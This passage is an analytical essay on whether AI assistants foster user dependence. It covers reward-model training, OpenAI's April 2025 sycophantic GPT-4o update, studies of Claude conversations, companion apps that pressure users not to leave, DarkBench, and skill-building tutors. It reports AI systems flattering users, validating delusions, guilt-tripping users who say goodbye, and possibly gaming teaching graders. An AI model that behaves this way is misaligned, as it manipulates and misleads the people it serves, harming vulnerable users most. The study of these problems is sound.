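*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of training an assistant on human approval. People compare or rate the assistant's replies. Developers use those ratings to train a second model, called a preference or reward model, to predict which replies people will like. They then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Companies now also train on examples written to match their own rules, but human ratings still matter a great deal.

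In the standard version of a reward model, if one reply scores *d* points more than another, people should prefer the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). If 70% of office workers prefer a finished spreadsheet formula to a lesson on how to write it, the reward model learns to score the formula about 0.85 points higher.

If the assistant writes a formula half the time and a lesson the other half, the developer can have it write four replies and keep the one with the highest score. Because formulas score higher, a worker gets a lesson only when all four replies are lessons, which happens one time in 16. The 30% of workers who preferred the lesson therefore rarely get one. Developers mostly adjust the assistant itself instead of choosing among finished replies, but that also pushes it toward formulas.

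A reward model may learn to score a lesson higher when the request mentions studying for an exam. But it can't easily learn how a response affects the user's later skill, because the worker rates the formula before finding out whether they could write another one alone. Training can therefore encourage dependence even if nobody at the company thinks about it.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

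According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update described there added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

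A modest change in how the signals are weighted can be enough to make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest reply 1 point higher, while user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and ratings for 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.4 points (0.8 minus 0.4). If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points (0.8 minus 0.6).

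OpenAI had some warning before the launch, because a few expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But its launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call." It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user tests look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

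The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled it after tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the investigation. Return visits are closer to a measure of dependence than whether people liked the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) still describes the harm as inadvertent. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases are evidence about the dangers of an assistant that agrees too readily, but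 they provide little evidence about lost skills.

OpenAI had relied on user preferences well before the April update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on how the company trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. But the approach raised the number of daily users, which employees could follow on internal dashboards. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

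In December 2025, as Google was becoming a stronger competitor, Sam Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." By then OpenAI knew what had gone wrong in April. It said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review. Altman seems to have deliberately accepted some risk of sycophancy to make ChatGPT more popular, but that isn't a plan to make people dependent.

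OpenAI had a financial reason to want people to return. It missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and too many subscribers were leaving, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). These departures suggest that if OpenAI was trying to make subscribers unable to leave, it was having little success.

### What people ask Claude to do for them

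Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, one Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest.

The ratings covered whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person did afterward. They also rated reliance and counted it as severe when someone seemed unable to function without the assistant, as in "I can't get through my day without you." The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

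| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the assistant | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Emotional attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

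Severe reliance was rare, but assistants have very many conversations. If they had 100 million a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, about 40,000 of those would show severe reliance.

The study does not estimate how many people have lost skills. Its screening removed most of the conversations in which programmers might have shown that they could no longer write code. It counted conversations instead of people, and it could detect reliance only when the conversation revealed it. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave out most deskilling because they don't think someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has become less empowered. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

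The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. Approval was below average when users seemed to have adopted values that weren't their own or acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave higher ratings than average.

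The drop in approval is less informative than it looks, because the researchers identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret. Someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more worrying for a company that learns from ratings, because users can't report a problem they don't notice. None of these approval figures are about reliance, so they don't show that people prefer conversations that make them dependent.

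Anthropic's training seems to weaken the link between approval and disempowerment. The researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best reply from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies among those picked would have risen with group size if the preference model had learned to favor them, and fallen if it had learned to protect users' independence. The share barely changed, so this preference model neither caused the problem nor did much to fix it.

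In the conversations that raised concerns, users mostly made requests like "write this for me" or "what should I do?" and accepted the result. Anthropic describes this as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude complying. This is good evidence of user demand, although Anthropic still decides how readily Claude complies.

### Whether people prefer an assistant that agrees with them

People who have risky conversations with Claude may differ from other users, so their higher ratings don't prove that agreement caused them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) by randomly assigning who got a sycophantic reply.

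They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. In one test, they gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticized what they had done. People who got support became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. On average, they also rated the quality of the chatbot's replies about 9% higher than the other group did, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

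Despite the paper's title, the experiments didn't measure dependence. After a single session, participants said how likely they were to return, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. The study also compared agreement with outright disapproval, so it can't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues tried a neutral version but dropped it because people often took it as agreement.

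Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it attracts users. That seems plausible for relationship advice, where nobody can easily prove the assistant wrong, but less so for paid work. An assistant that praises broken code will annoy a programmer as soon as the code fails, and programmers bring in a lot of the revenue.

The response to GPT-5 showed how strongly some people can prefer a particular assistant. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, describing it as less effusively agreeable, and removed GPT-4o. Many users complained that the new model was cold. One told Altman that the change had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend." OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers.

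OpenAI's first decision, to take away the model users were attached to, is hard to explain if it wanted to profit from their attachment. The second looks more like ordinary business, since the company sold people something they had loudly asked for. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The most attached users were evidently a small minority, but they still numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

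### When use is a poor guide to what people want

A company that gives people more of whatever they use most can still misjudge what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide rationally whether to start something but continue on impulse. The model's algorithm is designed to keep them engaged for as long as possible. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

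Suppose a chatbot has a chatty mode that keeps people talking for 20 minutes and a direct mode that solves the problem in 5. If a user accepts whichever mode it offers, the chatbot will always offer the chatty one. In Shirali's model, the user has to refuse the chatty mode more than three-quarters of the time before the direct mode becomes the better choice for the algorithm. With each refusal, the user gives up some help now in return for a better assistant later, so only people who look far enough ahead will refuse.

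Users can show the algorithm their real preference much more easily if they can click a button that means "not this," because they don't have to give up the help. This works even if clicking takes some effort and brings no immediate benefit. An office worker who wants lessons could tell the assistant so once instead of rejecting formula after formula. This result comes from a model in which the algorithm is very good at working out what different kinds of users are doing, and real companies may not be that good at it.

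### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest evidence of tactics that keep people using a product comes from companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, including Replika and Character.ai. In around 40% of them, the companion responded with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they were about to miss, or acting as though the user needed permission to go.

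The researchers then tested these tactics on about 3,300 American adults. Some versions increased engagement after people said goodbye, such as the number of messages they sent, by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Those who felt manipulated were more likely to say they would stop using the app.

One of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, showed none of this behavior, so a companion app doesn't have to work this way. The audit couldn't show whether managers at the other companies had asked for it. A chatbot might learn to plead with users because its training data included romantic fiction, or because tests rewarded longer conversations. But a company is more to blame if it has read its product's farewells and left them unchanged.

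These findings are weak evidence about general assistants. A companion app sells time with the character, so a user who says goodbye has stopped using the product. People usually open ChatGPT or Claude to get something done, and a company that charges a flat subscription doesn't earn more when they stay longer. But a general assistant can still serve as a companion for a small share of its users, even if the company doesn't market it that way. Among the Claude conversations with moderate or severe attachment, Sharma and colleagues most often found people using Claude in place of a therapist, and some treated it as a romantic partner.

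*DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested 14 general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for six kinds of manipulative behavior, including what it calls "user retention." The researchers gave the models 660 prompts and had other AI models grade the replies. Meta's Llama 3 70B showed user retention behavior on 97% of the prompts that tested for it.

The label "user retention" makes the *DarkBench* result sound worse than it is. The benchmark counts a reply as user retention when the model tries to build a friendship with the user, and many of the prompts invite one. It doesn't test whether anyone stays longer or finds it harder to cope alone. A plan to make money from lonely users probably doesn't explain why Llama scored highest, because Meta lets anyone download Llama and run it without paying for each conversation, although Meta also uses Llama models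 in its own assistant. The model may just have learned that friendly replies get good ratings.

### Putting AI where people will click on it

Interface design is better evidence of a deliberate decision than a chatbot's tone is, because someone has to choose where each button goes. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of AI features in 53 existing software products. Notion gave AI nearly a third of one toolbar. Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI and suggested the feature again when users closed the pop-up. WhatsApp turned its contact search bar into a way to ask Meta's assistant questions. Snapchat kept its AI assistant above users' conversations with friends, even for people who never used it.

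Companies would have had less reason to push these AI features if people had been asking for them. Beignon and colleagues suggest that companies want people to adopt AI partly to justify higher prices. The researchers don't claim that anyone meant to cause harm. Their examples aren't representative, because they came from software the researchers used and from what other people sent them.

A prominent button can get someone to try a feature, but it doesn't make them depend on it. Still, if the easiest way to start any document is to have AI write the first draft, a new employee who is still learning may never practice writing one.

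### The rules companies write for their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that discourage some kinds of dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection," such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It says Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably tell that dependence isn't good for them. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend improves their lives.

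In its Model Spec, the rulebook for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to flatter users or always agree with them. In October 2025 the company added a section meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

Rules like these can influence training directly. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training examples and rank possible replies, so the document can offset the influence of users' ratings. But the company admits that Claude won't always behave as the document intends.

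Even if AI models followed their developers' rules perfectly, much of the problem of dependence would remain. If an office worker types "just give me the formula," Claude's rules allow it to provide one every month for years. That respects the worker's choice, but the worker may never have considered whether they are happy to keep depending on Claude for this, and Claude can't tell much about that from a one-line request. OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance don't cover help with spreadsheets. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer learning modes, but users have to turn them on.

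Tests of whether models follow these rules have mostly covered sycophancy and emotional support. In late 2025, Anthropic used one Claude model to simulate a user over dozens of exchanges and another to grade the replies. Its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1.

The Claude 4.5 models did much worse when Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. Anthropic also hadn't selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may not have needed correcting.

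Anthropic explained the difference between the models by saying that it had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. So even a company with written rules against sycophancy adjusted the most capable of the three models partly according to what users would find pleasant. That could be a sensible judgment about tone, since constant criticism isn't helpful, but the same pressure to please users caused trouble at OpenAI.

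In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 97% of difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the test, so an outside group should repeat the test.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, comes closest to testing for skill. One of its six parts tests whether an assistant encourages learning when the user seems to want it. Across all six, the assistants gave low to moderate support to users' control over their own decisions and learning, and results varied widely between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. The benchmark grades what an assistant writes, so finding out whether users learned anything would require testing them without the assistant's help.

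### What company records could show

A company's internal records could distinguish deliberate design for dependence from an unnoticed side effect much better than any test of its products. Suppose a team compares its usual assistant with one that asks people to attempt each spreadsheet formula first. After three months, people using the second version write better formulas on their own but open the product 5% less often.

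If managers saw both the gain in skill and the lost visits, and rejected the second version because of the lost visits, they chose dependence, even if they never called it that. If the team measured only the visits and dropped the version without knowing about the gain in skill, the company moved toward dependence without choosing it. If people in the test could choose between the two versions, understood the difference and went back to the finished formulas, user demand is the better explanation.

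Investigators should therefore look for launches where return visits and a measure of users' welfare supported opposite decisions. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a partial example. Testers had doubts about it, but OpenAI released it because it did well in user tests, then reversed the decision within days. The doubts were about tone, however, and the published accounts don't describe anyone at OpenAI checking whether users could still do things for themselves.

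A pricing analysis showing that customers who can no longer work alone will accept higher prices would be strong evidence of intent if the company used it to decide what to build or charge. Bonuses tied to daily use would be too, if managers ignored warnings about users' skills. Families who say that ChatGPT contributed to suicides or delusions have sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement ahead of safety. Those cases could make some internal documents public, though mostly about mental health.

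A company may have no records of users' skill because nobody thought of measuring it, or because someone proposed a test and a manager decided it was better not to know. Emails about a rejected proposal would be more informative than the missing records.

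## Assistants designed to build skill, and whether people use them

An assistant that builds skill has to hold back some help. Besides scaffolding, it can withhold its answer until the user has tried the task, or occasionally leave the user to do a task alone. These methods require time and effort from the user, so companies will sell such assistants widely only if people use them anyway or if someone else, such as a school, pays.

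### One request answered two ways

Suppose the office worker's spreadsheet lists months in column A, regions in column B and sales amounts in column C. When the worker asks for March sales in the north, an ordinary assistant writes `=SUMIFS(C:C, A:A, "March", B:B, "North")`. The worker pastes it in and moves on.

A skill-building assistant might explain that SUMIFS adds up the values in one column for rows that meet certain conditions, then ask the worker to try it for March alone. The worker puts the amounts column last in the formula. The assistant hints that the column to add up comes first, and once the worker has fixed the formula, it asks them to add a condition for region. In April it only reminds them of the function's name. In May it waits for the worker's formula and checks it. Every few months it sets a new problem, such as adding up refunds over $100, and gives no help until the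 worker has finished.

*The Effortless Trap* (2026), which rates ways of using AI in teaching, marks that last step as required because work done with AI can't show that a student can think without it.

An assistant can also give the answer first and bring the problem back later for practice. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) uses this design. It found that students with a lot of homework often asked for the answer first as a sensible way to ration their effort. The office worker would get the formula now and a two-minute exercise on Friday. This suits people with deadlines, though they can easily skip the exercise.

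### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. People over-relied on the AI less often with these designs than when they immediately got its recommendation and an explanation.

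Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that best kept them from accepting bad advice. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking, who may have needed it least. The experiment did not test whether people could do the task alone a month later.

Holding back more help isn't always better, either. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people AI suggestions for finding the shortest path through a network or correcting a text. People were most likely to accept wrong suggestions when they got no explanation, less likely when they got a partial explanation that left some of the reasoning to them, and least likely when they got a full one.

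People take longer with tutors that ask questions. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people practiced for 13.3 minutes with a questioning tutor and about 7 minutes with tutors that gave the correct answer or an explanation. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), questioning also doubled the time people took, and they rated direct help as more practical.

People don't always mind the extra time. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, people with the tutor that asked questions reported lower costs than those who only got explanations, by 0.38 standard deviations. The difference was larger for people who started with low scores. But in *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), high school students showed more signs of stress with a tutor than with an AI that solved the problem, although they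 also did more of the thinking with the tutor.

Users can also misjudge which help teaches them more. Programming students in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) had either a tutor that questioned them or one that improved the prompts they wrote for an AI model. The questioning tutor had better effects, but students rated the prompt-improving tutor higher for helping them learn. In one session, they pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged. A company that trained its assistant on ratings like these would favor the less effective kind of tutoring.

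### Learning modes and the way out of them

OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode asks guiding questions, adjusts to the user's level and sets quizzes. OpenAI built it by giving ChatGPT extra written instructions. The company could change these instructions quickly, but they sometimes produced inconsistent behavior. It planned to train study mode's behavior into its main models later.

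If a student in study mode asks for the answer, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn. But Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) pointed out that students can turn the mode off at any time. Parents couldn't lock it on at launch, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. Aguirre's *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available* explains that students whose university buys ChatGPT Edu also turn the mode on themselves.

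Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning work similarly. Users choose them and can go back to ordinary answers when they like. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also has a learning style that leaves parts of a program for the user to write.

Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, is stricter. It withholds answers, and students can't turn this off, though they can ignore Khanmigo or open ChatGPT in another tab.

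Letting users easily leave a skill-building mode is a problem for people who find quick answers hard to resist, like the researcher in Fudenberg and Levine's model, because they have to keep resisting for the whole session. Teachers interviewed for *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) mostly wanted instructors to set limits on help. One warned that students with full freedom "will often gravitate toward the maximum help option."

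OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomized trial of study mode with more than 300 college students. Students with access scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used Google and YouTube, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. The trial had no group with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode teaches more than the product most students would otherwise use. OpenAI's accounts of the launch and the trial omit how many ChatGPT users turn study mode on.

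### A tutor one click away

Khanmigo has much better usage data. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in math used Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo available, during remedial sessions they already had to attend. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other math software.

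Students in the Khan Academy grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Earlier research on the exercises without an AI tutor suggests similar gains per hour of practice, so Khanmigo may have added little. In the second year, 96% of students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

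| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort replies such as "idk," or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-topic messages, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, because even a student who is thinking hard will give short answers to a tutor that asks questions.

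Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026. Students who remained in the remedial program practiced for 48 minutes a week that spring, up from 42 in the fall, but they still had only about 2.6 chats a week. Making the tutor easier to see doesn't seem to have been enough to get students to use it often.

Khan Academy's own account is similar. *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, though it averages 269,000 interactions each weekday. That share is far below the 96% in Tennessee, where students had set sessions and a single message counted as use. The founder, Sal Khan, called the tutor "a non-event" for many students, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

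Other AI tutors have also had low or declining use. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, studied an AI reading tutor for young children in two school districts. Among children working without a human helper, nearly half never used it, and average use was about 2 minutes a week in one district and 5 in the other, compared with the 30 the provider recommended. The children who used it tended to be the stronger students. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) found that students in a college cybersecurity course sent their AI tutor 142,526 queries, but 57.3% of the students cut back or stopped using it during the semester.

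Use is much higher when a teacher organizes it. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that 69% of students met the target for use in Google's trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers built Gemini into their lessons. Only 2% of Gemini's messages gave direct solutions. The share of students' questions that sought solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. Ghahramani takes this decline as proof that students wanted to understand the math, but they may also have learned that asking for answers didn't work.

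Supervision helped ordinary practice software too. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) found that protected time and supervision in class raised Khan Academy use in India from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Math scores rose by almost half a standard deviation.

Another approach is to make the tutor harder to avoid. In a second Tennessee experiment, an AI tutor appeared automatically, and students had to answer correctly to move on. Chalkbeat reports that they worked more slowly but more accurately. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found small gains on a later test without AI, but these were barely significant and mostly on material the students had practiced.

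Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo so that it starts conversations and asks students to explain their answers. Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the company had to make productive struggle "harder to sidestep." That may work in a classroom, but an adult who pays for an assistant can cancel it.

### What people say they want and would pay for

Surveys conflict on whether students want to be taught. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 65.6% of 330 students wanted a tutor to give hints so they could keep thinking, and only 3% wanted the correct answer. But in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68% of students preferred direct help, while 62% of educators preferred indirect help. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since asking for "the correct answer"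 sounds like cheating and asking for "direct help" sounds reasonable.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI help in different parts of life. The median answer was $5 a month for learning and skill development and $8.99 for workplace support. People valued help with learning about as much as help with running a household. These were stated amounts, and people often overstate what they would pay.

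The survey also didn't ask how much more or less people would pay for the same assistant if it made them do part of the work. A seller could find out by offering the office worker both versions at randomly chosen prices.

### A vocabulary app that needs learners to stay

Teaching and keeping users can sometimes go together. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, designed a system for MaiMemo, a Chinese vocabulary app with more than 2 million daily users. It chooses the next word for each learner by weighing how much they would learn against the chance that they would quit:

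*V* = *r* + *p* × *V*(next)

*V* is the value of all the learning still to come, *r* is what the learner gains from this word, *p* is the probability that they continue, and *V*(next) is the value of the learning after this word. If a hard course teaches 10 words a day and 80% of learners come back each day, they last five days on average and learn 50 words. If an easier course teaches 6 words a day and 90% come back, they last ten days on average and learn 60.

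The system also counts review as learning. In its model, the chance of remembering a word halves at regular intervals. If a review lengthens that interval from four days to eight, the chance of remembering the word after eight days rises from 25% to 50%.

Zhai and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 simulated learners over 28 days. With the best existing method, 11.2% of learners finished the course and the average exam score was 22.4%. With the new system, 31.1% finished and the average score was 55.9%. Removing the probability of quitting from the calculation worsened the results more than any other change they tried. When a method always chose the word learners were least likely to know, nearly all of them had quit by about day 20.

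In these tests, the new system was used only with simulated learners, which Zhai and colleagues built from 23 million records of people using MaiMemo. They used separate records for the training and testing simulations, but both could be wrong in the same way about when people give up.

MaiMemo can gain from this kind of teaching because its customers come to learn words, and those who quit stop learning. The system is designed to encourage continued use only because it leads to more learning. If the company also optimized the system for monthly subscription fees, it might start to teach more slowly. This kind of teaching is harder to sell to an office worker who wants a finished formula, because a lesson delays getting it.

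### The proposals in "Brainrot"

Chalkidis and Søgaard want general assistants to involve users more by default, an approach they call critical AI feedback. They told the model DeepSeek V3.2 to balance users' requests against protecting their cognitive abilities, and to ask questions instead of giving long answers. When someone wanted a recipe, the model normally wrote a long one, but with this instruction it asked questions first, which might lead the person to check the fridge. Developers could also reward such replies in training.

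They tried this on three invented requests and did not test it with users. Asking what is in the fridge would probably lead to a more suitable recipe but may not improve the user's cooking.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also propose that assistants encourage people to stop using them. In a "soft" version, the assistant would suggest a break when it detects that someone relies on it heavily. They expect people to ignore this, as smokers ignore warnings, so they think vulnerable users will probably need "hard" limits that shut the assistant off. They point out that free plans already cut people off, but to save the company money.

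This last point weakens their claim that developers have no economic reason to do any of this, since a company that charges a flat fee saves money on computing when subscribers use its product less. Better teaching might also reduce repeat questions. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) found that very confused programming students raised the same problem again 10.3% of the time after getting a direct answer, compared with 5.3% after other responses. The tutor may have given direct answers in the hardest cases, though, which could explain the difference. The savings would also be small compared with the revenue from a lost subscription.

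### Buyers who want skill

Schools buy software partly to raise test scores, and students usually take those tests without AI. This gives sellers a reason to build assistants that teach and to pay for trials showing that they do, as Google and OpenAI have done. But schools pay little per student. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student a year in Tennessee, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. Khan Academy is a nonprofit, so its work doesn't show that teaching is profitable.

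Professional bodies create a similar demand through their exams. Someone studying for a law or accounting exam has good reason to pay for a tutor that makes them practice, because they will have to answer the questions alone. MaiMemo's records came from people learning words for a graduate entrance exam. This demand mostly ends once the candidate passes.

Employers are less reliable buyers because most check only finished work and trained employees can leave. They are more likely to pay for teaching if they test staff without AI or if clients insist on qualified people.

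Chalkidis and Søgaard are therefore mostly right about general assistants that people buy to get work done. But they overlook customers who will face a test without the assistant, and these customers give sellers a limited reason to teach.

### Measuring skill and paying for it

A buyer who wants to pay for skill first needs to measure it. The most direct way is to test people without help, but the comparison has to account for where they started. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help on logic puzzles later got 3.42 items right per minute by themselves, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Those who asked for help may have been weaker to begin with, so the study estimated their starting ability separately.

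Khan Academy is studying a measure that is easier to collect, which is whether a student can solve the next problem without help. It can record this during ordinary practice, but a student may get the next problem right by copying the steps they have just seen. A seller could also raise the score by making the next problem almost identical to the last one.

OpenAI has developed a broader set of measures with the University of Tartu and Stanford. AI graders judge whether conversations follow good teaching practice and track signs of persistence over time. The measures also include standardized tests and, where schools provide them, exam scores. A study in Estonia was to cover nearly 20,000 students. OpenAI had published no long-term results when Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported on the project in March. A comment from Durham University's *OpenAI says AI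 is good for learning* expressed skepticism about a company inventing a new measure for its own product.

The graders are the main concern, because OpenAI also plans to use the results to improve its models. A model trained to score well with a grader could learn to sound like a good teacher without teaching any better. Scores on exams set by someone else are harder to manipulate.

A seller can choose the most flattering result even when the exam is independent. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers Oreopoulos and Low's estimate of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation to the headline range of 0.06 to 0.08 SD. Both estimates are legitimate, but a district that pays for every student it enrolls gets the smaller gain.

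Paying sellers for results would give them a direct reason to teach. In the earlier example with a rival, teaching users until they no longer needed the assistant reduced the seller's profit by 5 a year. Teaching would be more profitable if the fee for users' improvement exceeded that loss.

Paying sellers for learning gains is difficult because real gains are small and test scores are noisy. Suppose a district pays $5 for each percentile point that a seller's students gain over a comparison group. In Tennessee the gain was 1.3 points a term, which would earn the seller $6.50 per student. But if the final scores of students who start level have a standard deviation of 17 points, the difference between two groups of 100 would typically vary by about 2.4 points through chance alone, so the seller's income would depend more on luck than on teaching. Reducing the chance variation to 0.4 points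 would take about 3,600 students in each group.

A seller paid this way could also drill students on the questions it expects, test them right after practice, or recruit students who were about to improve anyway. A later exam with new questions, written by someone else, would prevent the drilling and early testing, and random assignment would prevent the selective recruiting.

The contract also has to cover everyone who started. Many of the Tennessee students caught up and left the remedial sessions, and Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the comparison. If the buyer paid only for students still enrolled at the end, the seller would earn nothing for those who improved enough to leave, and could raise its average by driving away those who were struggling.

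## Laws and purchasing rules that could change the incentive

A school that pays for learning gains changes the incentive only for the sellers it buys from. A law can reach every seller, but it has to target whatever makes dependence profitable. By December 2026, lawmakers had done the most to make switching easier and had begun to address emotional dependence. They had mostly left it to employers and professional bodies to deal with the loss of skills.

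### Taking an assistant's memory to a rival

Three EU laws give customers some right to take their data elsewhere.

| Law | Whom it binds | What the customer can take | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 20 | Companies that process personal data automatically, with the person's consent or under a contract | Personal data the person provided | Applies since May 2018 |
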